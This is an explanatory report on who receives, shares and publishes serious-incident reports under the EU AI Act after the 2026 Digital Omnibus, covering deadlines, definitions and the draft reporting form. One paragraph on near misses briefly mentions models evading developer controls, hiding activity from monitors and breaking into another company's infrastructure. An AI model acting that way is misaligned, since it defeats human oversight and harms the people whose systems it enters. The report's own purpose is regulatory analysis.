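# Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act: who receives them, who shares them and what is published

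## The AI Act's authorities and timetable

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some practices, sets conditions for uses of AI that could endanger people's health, safety or rights, and adds separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It also requires companies to report serious incidents, which are broadly events where AI leads to death, grave harm or a breach of fundamental rights. This report explains whom a company must tell when its AI system or model causes serious harm in the EU, who else learns of it, and what the authorities publish. The answers also determine whether the EU has anything like a central repository, meaning a single store, held by an EU body, that collects all such reports in a common format and that authorities can search.

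The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems and widened the European Commission's powers. Much of the commentary on these duties describes the Act before these changes. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole Act, shows the deleted and new wording side by side.

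### Who and what the Act covers

A provider is the company or body that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and an employer who uses it is the deployer. The reporting duties fall mainly on providers, wherever they are based, although the deployer will often be the first to see that something has gone wrong.

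The Act also distinguishes systems from models. A chatbot is a system, something people use directly. It runs on a language model, which is a general-purpose model that other companies may use to build quite different systems.

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Annex I lists EU product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use and AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. Machinery used to be treated like the other Annex I products, but the Omnibus removed it from the Act's ordinary high-risk regime. The Commission must now add matching requirements, including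 incident reporting, to the separate EU law on machinery, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The Act distinguishes general-purpose models by whether they pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A provider whose model meets the test must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The amount of computation used in training is a proxy for what the finished model can do, and is easier to measure.

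Reports on high-risk systems go first to a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks products already on the market and can order their correction or withdrawal. Every member state had to designate at least one for AI by 2 August 2025, and to name one as its single point of contact. Many were late. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Omnibus, lists only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having notified a final contact point, and Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as having notified one provisionally. A country without a notified contact point may still have an authority, but providers will be less sure where to send a report.

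The AI Office is the main body at EU level and supervises general-purpose models and some AI systems. It has no legal existence separate from the Commission. Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission, so a report to the AI Office is legally a report to the Commission.

Two other bodies, the AI Board and the Scientific Panel, advise on the Act, but companies do not send them incident reports. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat but has no vote. The Commission selects the independent experts on the Scientific Panel, which can alert the AI Office to systemic risks from general-purpose models.

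### Two reporting duties

The Act contains one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for systemic-risk models.

| | Article 73 | Article 55(1)(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a systemic-risk model |
| Who receives the report | Market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
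| What the report covers | Any serious incident | Relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| Time limit | 15 days at most after awareness, less for certain grave incidents | "Without undue delay", with no number of days |

Article 73 requires providers to report a serious incident to an authority in the country where it happened. If the same recruitment software causes a serious incident in Portugal and another in Poland, the provider must report to an authority in each country. The Omnibus added an exception, in Article 75(1a), that sends reports on certain high-risk systems to the AI Office instead. Under Article 55, the AI Office always receives reports, and the provider must also track and document incidents.

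The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks and accountability among the aims of the reporting duty in Article 73. The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for guidance on that article, but the Commission didn't release a draft for consultation until 26 September 2025. The final version had not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline. Providers of systemic-risk models have had a reporting template since 4 November 2025.

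### The timetable

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, with exceptions for some provisions. Article 111 adds grace periods for systems and models already on the market. The dates below follow the amended text.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, including that of a serious incident; the original prohibited practices |
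| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55(1)(c); rules on the authorities, confidentiality and most penalties |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force of the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Everything without a date of its own, including the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material, subject to conditions; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
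| 2 August 2027 | End of the grace period for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Latest date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Latest date for AI components of certain large EU information systems, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 |

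Providers of systemic-risk models have therefore had to report serious incidents since August 2025, except for those older models. The duty was hard to enforce for the first year because the Commission's powers to fine model providers (Article 101), demand documents, evaluate a model and request corrective measures began to apply only on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

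The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules. It moved the date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union explained in recital 40 of the preamble that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were behind schedule. According to the recital, applying the rules on time would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date could justify.

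### Does Article 73 already apply?

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, but published accounts differ on whether it also postponed the duty to report incidents involving them.

Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page on the Latvian central bank's website, gives 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 as the dates for the reporting duty itself. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 73 began to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated online copy of the provision, gives the same date, but its label uses the Act's general date and does not address the effect of the Omnibus.

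The earlier date is correct on the Act's wording. The amended Article 113(c) assigns the 2027 and 2028 dates to Chapter III, Sections 1, 2 and 3, except for one paragraph on Commission guidelines. Those sections cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, which none of the exceptions in Article 113 mentions, so the general date applies to it. The law firm Steptoe likewise says that the Omnibus does not change the application date of any obligation it does not specifically address.

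The deleted text supports the same reading. Until July 2026, Article 113(c) set 2 August 2027 as the start date for "Article 6(1) and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation". Article 6(1) makes product-related systems high-risk, and "corresponding obligations" is broad enough to include reporting incidents with them. The new version omits that phrase. As written, the amendment therefore brings Article 73 forward by a year for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts, although it was meant to give providers more time. Digital Policy Alert describes the change the same way and traces the narrower wording to the Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025.

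The Latvian reading does fit the purpose of the reform. Article 72, in the same chapter as Article 73, requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and the Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Lawmakers who expected providers to start monitoring in August 2026 would hardly have set that deadline thirteen months later. Still, recital 40 also mentions only Sections 1, 2 and 3, and the reform's general purpose is a weak reason to add a fourth item to such an exact list.

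The disagreement matters much less in practice than it seems, because the duty to report is in application but covers almost no systems yet. Article 73 binds only "providers of high-risk AI systems". Article 6 determines which systems those are, and it is in Chapter III, Section 1, which the Omnibus did postpone. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk based on the uses listed in Annex III does not apply until 2 December 2027, and the rule for Annex I products does not apply until August 2028.

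Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to providers and deployers of high-risk systems already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if the design changes significantly from that date onwards. The prohibitions in Article 5 are the exception. The quoted phrase is imprecise because Chapter III starts to apply in stages. The dates in Article 113(c) are the ones that make sense here, since the aim was to give providers of high-risk systems more time. A recruitment tool on sale in December 2026 falls within this grace period, so its provider owes no report under Article 73, even if the tool already fits the description of a high-risk system in Annex III.

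Trials are a narrow exception. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems in real conditions before they go on sale, and Article 60(7) requires them to report any serious incident during a test to the national market surveillance authority in accordance with Article 73. Article 60 is in Chapter VI, which the Omnibus did not postpone, and it identifies the systems by referring directly to the annexes. The grace period does not exempt these trials either, since it covers systems already on the market or in service. An incident in such a trial is the one clear case in which an authority could receive a compulsory report under Article 73 today. Providers may also report voluntarily.

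The number of compulsory Article 73 reports should therefore be zero or close to it, and the lack of reports at a national authority can't be used to estimate how often high-risk uses of AI cause harm. Reports will arrive gradually from December 2027 because, under Recital 39, if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date, the grace period also covers later units of the same unchanged design. Systems for public authorities lose this exemption in August 2030, but a private employer could use an old, unaltered hiring tool for years without its provider ever coming under Article 73. For now, nearly all the serious incidents that companies must report under the AI Act involve systemic-risk models, and the reports go to the AI Office.

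## What counts as a serious incident

The AI Office and the national authorities are owed reports only of "serious incidents", a term that Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it results, "directly or indirectly", in at least one of four things:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" to the management or operation of critical infrastructure
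- (c) a breach of obligations under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the definition of a serious incident unchanged, though it reworded the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of smaller companies. Older commentary on what counts as a serious incident is therefore still usable, even where its dates are wrong.

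### The Commission's draft guidance

The Act explains few of the terms in Article 3(49). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote of "broad industry criticism" from companies trying to build reporting procedures around them. An earlier academic article, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, raised the question of how anyone could apply the threshold for "serious" uniformly.

The fullest official explanation is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which was published for consultation in September 2025 and covers only high-risk systems. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Latvijas Banka still lists the guidance as a draft. Even a final version would give only the Commission's view, because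 the Court of Justice of the EU has final authority to interpret the Act.

The consultation closed on 7 November 2025. In the European Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the AI Office promised to publish a summary of the results. That doesn't seem to have appeared either, so the objections have had no public answer. The questionnaire asked people whether they agreed with the Commission's examples, yes or no, and gave them only 500 characters to explain a no. Pandit (2025) published a longer version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers, *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*, because of the "extremely short character limit".

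### Incidents, malfunctions and causes

A provider first has to decide whether there was an incident. The European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The Commission does not want providers to draw a strict line between the two. Its examples are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. These are common in software, so this part of the definition excludes very little, and whether an event counts as a serious incident depends almost entirely on the harm that follows.

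The Commission's description poorly fits cases where a system causes harm while working exactly as designed. One of the Commission's examples is a lending model that uses postcodes as an input and so keeps rejecting applicants from mostly minority neighbourhoods. The Commission clearly wants to hear about such a model, but because the model has not deviated from its design, a provider could argue from the Commission's wording that no incident took place.

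The incident must also have caused the harm. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the incident. A provider must report if a causal link is reasonably likely, even if it isn't certain.

"Indirectly" covers cases where harm results from a person relying on the system's output. If a system misreads a medical image and a doctor relies on that reading and gives the patient the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly harmed the patient. A recruitment tool indirectly harms qualified candidates if it rejects them because of their gender and the employer looks only at the applications that pass. Many high-risk systems advise people who then make the decision, so a rule limited to direct harm would miss much of the harm these systems contribute to.

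The test is hard to apply when a human makes the final decision. In another of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. If the doctor would have missed it anyway, the system's error was not a cause. The provider has probably never seen the patient's file, so it will often be unable to tell whether that is the case.

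The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a lobby group for banks and other financial firms, objects to this part of the draft in its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025). It finds the combination of "likely to be causal" and "indirect causality" confusing without quantitative criteria. The complaint is fair, but a number would not help much, because the difficulty is finding out what the doctor would have done.

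The Commission would count indirectly caused harm only if people used the system for its intended purpose or misused it in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. Harm from a user's unexpected error is outside the definition.

### Death and harm to health

For harm to health, the European Commission adapted a list from EU guidance on medical devices. Serious harm includes:

- a life-threatening illness or injury
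- temporary or permanent impairment of a part or function of the body
- a stay in hospital, or a longer one
- medical or surgical treatment to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment
- a chronic disease, or a psychological one that stops someone from functioning day to day
- harm to a foetus, and birth defects

This threshold is fairly low. An operation that takes longer than planned can meet it if the extra time is clinically relevant, and so can one unplanned night in hospital.

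However, many injuries of this kind will never lead to a report under Article 73. If the AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73(10) limits reports to infringements of fundamental rights, and the separate law on medical devices covers injuries to patients. This probably applies to the Commission's example of the misread medical image. An injury caused by a system that ranks emergency calls is a better example of what Article 73 still covers, since the Act lists that use in Annex III.

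### Disruption of critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, equipment, networks and systems necessary for an essential service, such as electricity or drinking water. A disruption has to be both serious and irreversible to count. The European Commission considers a disruption serious if, for example, it destroys key infrastructure or might put lives in imminent danger. Its examples also include "disruption in social and economic activities", which could cover almost any power cut.

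The requirement that the disruption be irreversible is much harder to meet. If a faulty AI system blacks out a city for a day and the operator restores the supply, the disruption is serious but reversible, so it isn't a serious incident under point (b). It could still be one under point (a) if someone died as a result.

The Commission counts some damage as "irreversible" even though time and money can repair it. A disruption can qualify if the operator has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or if the damage disables a power substation or rail junction that would take years to replace. The loss of patient data or financial records that nobody can reliably reconstruct also counts, as does contamination of water, soil or air. AFME accepted these examples and did not ask for others.

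An operator may need weeks to find out whether it can recover its records, but the deadline for reporting such an incident is two days. The Commission says a provider who isn't sure should send an initial report.

Point (b) will probably produce few reports. The Commission considers that other EU laws already require equivalent reports from the operators of critical infrastructure, so under Article 73 it expects providers of AI systems in that sector to report only infringements of fundamental rights. Its example is a system that manages power shortages by cutting off low-income areas first. The reportable event is the discrimination, whether or not the power cut is reversible.

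### Infringements of fundamental rights

The word "serious" appears in points (a), (b) and (d), but not in point (c). Read literally, the definition covers any breach of a law protecting fundamental rights, even if it affects one person in a minor way.

The European Commission reads it more narrowly. It would have providers report only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", meaning rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. It gives three examples:

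- a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender
- a credit scoring system that excludes people whose names come from a certain region, or who live in certain neighbourhoods
- a biometric identification system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds

The Commission argues that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive a flow of reports that call for no action. The practical argument is good, but the textual one is close to circular, because Article 3(49) defines "serious incident", and using the term in Article 73 can't add a condition to its definition. The OECD's definition of a serious AI incident requires a "serious" violation of human rights or a "serious" breach of the law. The Commission reproduces that definition in a footnote and wants to align with it where possible,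 but the AI Act has no equivalent qualifier.

Scale is also a poor measure of seriousness. If a facial recognition system misidentifies one man and the police unlawfully hold him for a month, that is a grave infringement of his rights. It would be a serious incident under the Act's wording, even though it did not happen on a large scale. A threshold that required either gravity or scale would exclude trivial cases but still include this one.

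AFME also found the text ambiguous without the missing word. It pointed out that the Commission refers to a large scale in one paragraph but seems to include single incidents elsewhere. One of the examples of indirect causation does involve a single person, who is refused a loan after a scoring system wrongly flags them as unreliable. AFME asked for objective criteria for "large scale" and for clarity on whether the condition also applies to deployers. The questionnaire asked for examples of infringements "on a large scale" without asking whether scale was the right test.

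AFME's other main complaint was about duplicate reports. It argued that incidents affecting fundamental rights would already come under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that a company should have to report only once. Article 33 of the GDPR, which AFME cited, requires reports of personal data breaches, meaning security failures such as leaks and unauthorised access. A credit model can discriminate against thousands of people without any such breach. AFME's concern about paperwork is understandable, because the industry it represents already reports incidents under several laws, but its proposal goes too far because it would remove many of the cases that point (c) exists to cover.

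The dispute matters because point (c) is the only part of the definition that applies to medical devices and to Annex III systems where another EU law already requires equivalent reports. For all of these, whether the authority receives a report depends on the vaguest threshold in the definition.

### Harm to property and the environment

The European Commission regards damage to property as serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The cost should exceed 5% of the purchase price, but it is not decisive. Other factors include the property's cultural or historical significance, the effect on people's livelihoods, and whether the property can be restored.

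The 5% threshold is the only number in the Commission's account of the four harms, and it produces odd results. Damage of €1 million to equipment that cost €50 million is 2% of the price and falls below the threshold, while the destruction of a €100 appliance exceeds it. The Commission says in a footnote that assessments of seriousness should generally consider the scale, scope and monetary value of the harm. That might exclude the appliance, but it would not make the €1 million loss count as serious.

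To judge whether environmental harm is serious, the Commission relies on existing EU law on environmental liability and environmental crime. The factors are the area's condition before the damage, how long the damage lasts, how far it extends and whether it is reversible. The Commission's examples, such as contamination of environmental resources, are brief and general.

### Widespread infringements

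Article 73 also refers to a "widespread infringement", which has its own definition in Article 3(61). It is an act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms their collective interests across borders. There are two ways to meet the definition, which the Act joins with neither "and" nor "or" but which make most sense as alternatives:

- The infringement has harmed, or is likely to harm, people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or took place, the one where the provider or its representative is based or, if a deployer is responsible, the one where the deployer is established.
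- The same operator commits infringements with common features in at least three member states at the same time, and these cause or are likely to cause harm.

If a design flaw in an Irish company's hiring tool leads it to reject women unlawfully in France and Germany, the case probably meets the first test. The European Commission gives environmental protection, public health and the functioning of democratic institutions as examples of collective interests.

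In the Commission's view, a widespread infringement counts as a serious incident only if it meets the definition in Article 3(49). Its spread across borders then shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to two. The words "likely to harm" in Article 3(61) therefore have little effect, since an infringement that has not yet led to one of the four results in Article 3(49) need not be reported.

On the narrow reading of point (c), providers need to report only large-scale infringements of rights. Many of those will involve software sold in several countries and will count as widespread, so providers would have two days to report them. These are also the cases in which it is hardest to establish that anyone has broken the law.

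### Near misses and dangerous behaviour

Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious only if it leads to one of the four results, so a near miss does not count. If a system ranks a heart attack as a minor emergency call and the dispatcher overrules it, the provider has no serious incident to report, even if this happens every week. The word "likely" in Article 73 doesn't change that, because it refers to the link between the system and a harm that has already occurred.

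The AI Act has no equivalent to what the OECD calls an "AI hazard", an event that is only potentially harmful. Other EU laws do cover potential harm. The European Commission notes that the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers incidents capable of causing severe disruption. The EU's law on medical devices includes events that might have led to death or serious harm.

Excluding near misses fits poorly with the aim of detecting risks early, because a report comes only after someone has suffered harm or a company has broken the law. But near misses are far more common than accidents, and an authority with a small staff could not examine them all.

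Point (c) narrows the gap because it requires a breach of the law but no injury, so a system that unlawfully exposes or misuses sensitive data on a large scale can cause a serious incident before anyone suffers a loss. Article 20 narrows it further. A provider who learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities, even if no incident has occurred. That duty is among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed.

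For general-purpose models the gap is more worrying, because some of the most important warning signs may involve no harm. A model might try to get around its developer's controls and fail, or hide what it is doing from the people monitoring it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into part of another company's infrastructure was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Whether events during laboratory testing count is also disputed. The Commission can instead ask companies directly about dangers that are not incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a request to OpenAI and Anthropic that covered reports of new models becoming harder to monitor.

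### Why the definition fits models badly

Article 3(49) refers to an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", but Article 55 requires reports from providers of models. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only once it has further components, such as a user interface.

On a literal reading, providers of systemic-risk models must report only when a system built on their model leads to one of the four harms. Article 55 would still cover many incidents, including harm caused by a provider's own chatbot, but not harm caused by a model that isn't part of any system, or the theft of a model before anyone has used it. The alternative is to read "model" in place of "system" when applying the definition to Article 55. This suits the purpose of the article better, because the dangers the article addresses come from the model itself, but it requires changing a word that lawmakers defined with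 care.

Another problem is that a model's provider may be far removed from the harm. In one of AFME's examples, a recruitment system runs on another company's general-purpose model, and an update to the model introduces a new bias that makes the system reject candidates from a particular group. The model has "indirectly" led to discrimination, but its provider may never find out, because the rejected candidates deal with an employer and the employer deals with the recruitment firm. If the same update affects fifty recruitment tools, each firm might see too few cases to call the infringement large-scale. Only the model's provider could add up the cases, and it would need the firms to report them.

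The European Commission acknowledges that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and its draft guidance does not adapt the definition to models. The 5% figure and the "large scale" condition therefore have no official status for reports under Article 55. For models, the Commission refers providers to separate guidelines, a separate reporting template and the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Code uses wider categories than the four in Article 3(49).

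## Reports on high-risk systems, step by step

Once an event meets the definition of a serious incident, Article 73 governs what the provider and the authority do next. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus did not change the article's wording, although it changed which products the article covers. The European Commission's draft guidance adds many practical details but is unfinished. Several of its lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, and a sentence on when providers should contact their outside assessors breaks off after its colon.

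### From the deployer to the provider

Article 26(5) requires a deployer who identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The authority may hear of an incident from the deployer days before the provider's report arrives.

The European Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. The Commission would treat a provider as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. That is harsh on small deployers. An employer that emails its provider on a Friday evening and hears nothing by Saturday evening would have to report and investigate a fault in software whose code it has never seen. The Commission does not explain what happens if the provider replies after the 24 hours have passed.

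### The deadlines

The provider must report immediately after it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 also sets outer limits, which run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident:

- two days for a widespread infringement, or for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
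- 15 days for any other serious incident

If an incident fits more than one of these descriptions, the shortest limit applies. The limits are maximums, so a provider who finds the likely cause on the third day can't wait until the fifteenth. Article 73(2) also requires faster reports for more severe incidents. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was responsible.

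A company has longer to report a death than a power failure because the shortest deadline is for events that could affect many people at once. These deadlines follow the EU's law on medical devices, which also uses two, 10 and 15 days and reserves the two-day limit for serious threats to public health.

Article 73 does not define a day. The EU's general rules on time limits, in Regulation 1182/71, count calendar days and exclude the day of the event. They also guarantee at least two working days in any period of two days or more, so a provider who learns of a widespread infringement on a Friday has until the end of Tuesday.

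It is not entirely clear whose knowledge starts the deadlines, because they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a deployer's knowledge started the provider's deadline, a provider could miss a two-day deadline before it had heard of the incident. The better reading is that the deployer's knowledge counts only when the deployer has to make the report itself. Article 73(5) uses the same phrase about submitting an incomplete report, where it can only mean a deployer who is reporting. The European Commission is inconsistent, counting from the provider's awareness when it lists the deadlines but writing "provider/deployer" when it discusses infrastructure. A cautious provider would count from the date when either it or the deployer first became aware.

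A provider who doesn't yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. The Commission says that providers *should* do this if they couldn't otherwise report on time. Article 73 sets no deadline for the complete report, so an authority that wants it by a certain date will have to ask for it. By comparison, the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

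### Investigation and repairs

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It has to assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. For some products it must also cooperate with a notified body, an outside organisation that assesses products before they go on sale. The European Commission expects providers to respond within 24 hours.

Most companies will want to fix the fault straight away, but a fix can destroy the evidence. Article 73(6) therefore forbids any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, unless the provider has informed the authorities first. The Commission's examples of relevant alterations include:

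- updating the software, replacing hardware or changing the configuration of components involved in the incident
- overwriting training data or disabling monitoring tools
- changing log files, sensor data or the algorithm that made the decision

Article 73(6) mentions only alterations made as part of an investigation, so a company could argue that an emergency patch is a repair and falls outside the rule. The Commission would apply the rule to any change that could hamper the authority's assessment. This reading goes beyond the wording, but the rule would achieve little without it, because a patch removes evidence even when the company calls it a repair.

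The provider has to inform the authority but does not need its permission, so it can switch off a dangerous function minutes after sending a notice. Saving a copy of the faulty version first is sensible, although neither Article 73 nor the draft guidance expressly requires it.

### What the authority must do within seven days

The market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving the provider's report to take "appropriate measures" under Article 19 of the EU's market surveillance regulation (2019/1020). That article covers products that present a serious risk. If nothing else would remove the risk, the authority must ensure that the maker withdraws or recalls the product, or must prohibit its sale.

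Seven days is very little time to investigate a complex system, especially if the first report is incomplete, so the deadline makes more sense as a limit for deciding whether people need protection now. The authority doesn't have to intervene every time, since Article 73(11) expressly mentions incidents on which an authority has taken no action. It must still notify the Commission of those incidents and, in cases about fundamental rights, inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

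Under Article 74, the authority can check the provider's account by demanding the system's documentation and the data that the provider used to train and test it. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies with the high-risk requirements, and only after tests and audits based on that material have failed or proved insufficient.

Trials in real conditions, the one clear source of compulsory reports today, have their own rule. Under Article 76, an authority that learns of a serious incident in a trial can suspend or end the trial on its territory, or require changes to it. If the system is also being trialled in other countries, the authority must send its reasons for acting to the authorities there.

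### The draft reporting form

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* is a draft form published with the guidance. It has five sections.

| Section | What the provider enters | Fields that would help compare reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Administrative information | The authority and its reference number; dates of the incident, its detection and the report; whether the report is initial, follow-up or final; type of harm; contact details; reports already made under other laws | Dates, type of report, type of harm |
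| 2. AI system information | Registration number in the EU database; name and intended purpose; model, serial and batch numbers; software version | Registration number, software version |
| 3. Incident information | What went wrong, the effects and the likely cause; estimated number of users affected; who was operating the system; remedial actions; who first reported the problem | Number of users affected |
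| 4. Provider analysis | Early findings, actions so far and further plans; in a final report, the root causes; whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and still finds it adequate | Yes-or-no answers about the risk assessment |
| 5. General comments | Anything else | None |

The registration number is the most useful of these fields. Providers must enter most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them, so authorities in Portugal and Poland could tell from the number that they had the same product, even if it was sold under different names. The software version would then show whether both incidents involved the same update. Products such as lifts and toys have no such number, so authorities would have to match them by name and model.

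Providers report the type of harm by ticking boxes, which makes it easy to count reports by category. But the boxes don't quite match the Act. One is for "all other reportable incidents", although the definition in Article 3(49) is a closed list. There is no box for a widespread infringement, so an authority could not tell from the ticked boxes whether the provider had two days to report or 15.

The number of "users affected" is likely to be misleading. A hiring tool, for example, is used by employers but harms applicants. If a faulty tool rejected 3,000 applicants at four companies, one provider might enter 4 and another 3,000. A separate field for the number of people harmed would solve this.

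Causes are also hard to compare across reports, because providers describe them in their own words. An authority looking for every incident that began with a faulty update would have to read all the reports, probably in several languages. The form has no field for the general-purpose model a system runs on, so a fault that spread from one model to many products would be hard to find. It also has no field for other countries where the same incident occurred, though a provider could mention them in the comments or in the space for reports made under other laws.

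Some of the form's terms suggest that the Commission adapted it from one for physical products. One field is for the date when the "manufacturer" knew that the incident was reportable. Others are for batch numbers and firmware, and will be blank in most reports about software.

The European Commission's form ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. This addresses providers who may worry that a report amounts to an admission of fault. A provider can also file a final report explaining why the incident turned out not to be reportable, which should make companies more willing to report early.

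The form will make reports comparable only if every country uses it. Article 73 requires the Commission to issue guidance but does not empower it to impose a form, so a national authority could design its own.

### Sectors that already report incidents

Some companies already have to report incidents under other EU laws. To reduce duplication, Article 73(9) and (10) limit their reports under the AI Act to infringements of fundamental rights. Other products either have no such exception or are not covered by Article 73 at all.

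| Sector or product | Main EU reporting rules outside the AI Act | What providers report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Infringements of fundamental rights, if the provider is subject to DORA |
| Critical infrastructure | NIS2 Directive and Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Infringements of fundamental rights, in the Commission's view |
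| Medical devices | Regulations (EU) 2017/745 and 2017/746 | Infringements of fundamental rights |
| Lifts, toys and most other Annex I, Section A products | Product safety laws | Every serious incident |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation, with new AI rules due by 2 August 2028 | Nothing |
| Cars, aircraft and trains | Their own safety laws | Nothing |

The exceptions for finance and critical infrastructure depend on whether the provider is subject to equivalent reporting duties (Article 73(9)), and the provider may be a software firm from outside the sector. A&O Shearman's law firm summary, *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), instead describes the exceptions by sector, as the Commission does, and presents them as a remedy for "reporting fatigue".

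This matters most for critical infrastructure. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators to notify an authority within 24 hours of incidents that significantly disrupt, or could significantly disrupt, essential services. A water company that develops its own AI system to control its pumps is both the operator and the provider, so the exception applies to it. If the company buys the system from a software firm, that firm may have no duties under the directive. If it has none, the wording of Article 73(9) means it must report every serious incident.

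The European Commission skips this step when it limits reports from these sectors to fundamental rights. If the system the water company bought contaminated the drinking water and people died, the software firm would not, on the Commission's reading, have to report it under Article 73. The water company would notify the authority responsible for keeping services running, which might have no reason to ask who else uses the software. The market surveillance authority, which could order a recall, might never hear about the incident.

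Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission seems to assume the opposite. It says that a provider who learns that its system caused an irreversible disruption that an operator has reported under NIS2 should also consider the event a serious incident under the AI Act. This advice would have little point if the provider then had nothing to report. The wording of Article 73(9) is the safer guide until the Commission settles the matter.

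In finance, the exception covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. DORA already requires financial firms to report major IT incidents using standard templates. A bank that builds its own scoring model therefore reports only infringements of fundamental rights under Article 73. A software company that sells such models to banks may not be covered by DORA, in which case it may have to report all serious incidents. This difference will rarely matter, because unfair credit and insurance decisions nearly always harm people's fundamental rights. In one of the Commission's examples, an insurer's tool infers genetic conditions from people's pharmacy purchases and raises their premiums without their consent. This must still be reported because it infringes their rights to privacy and equality.

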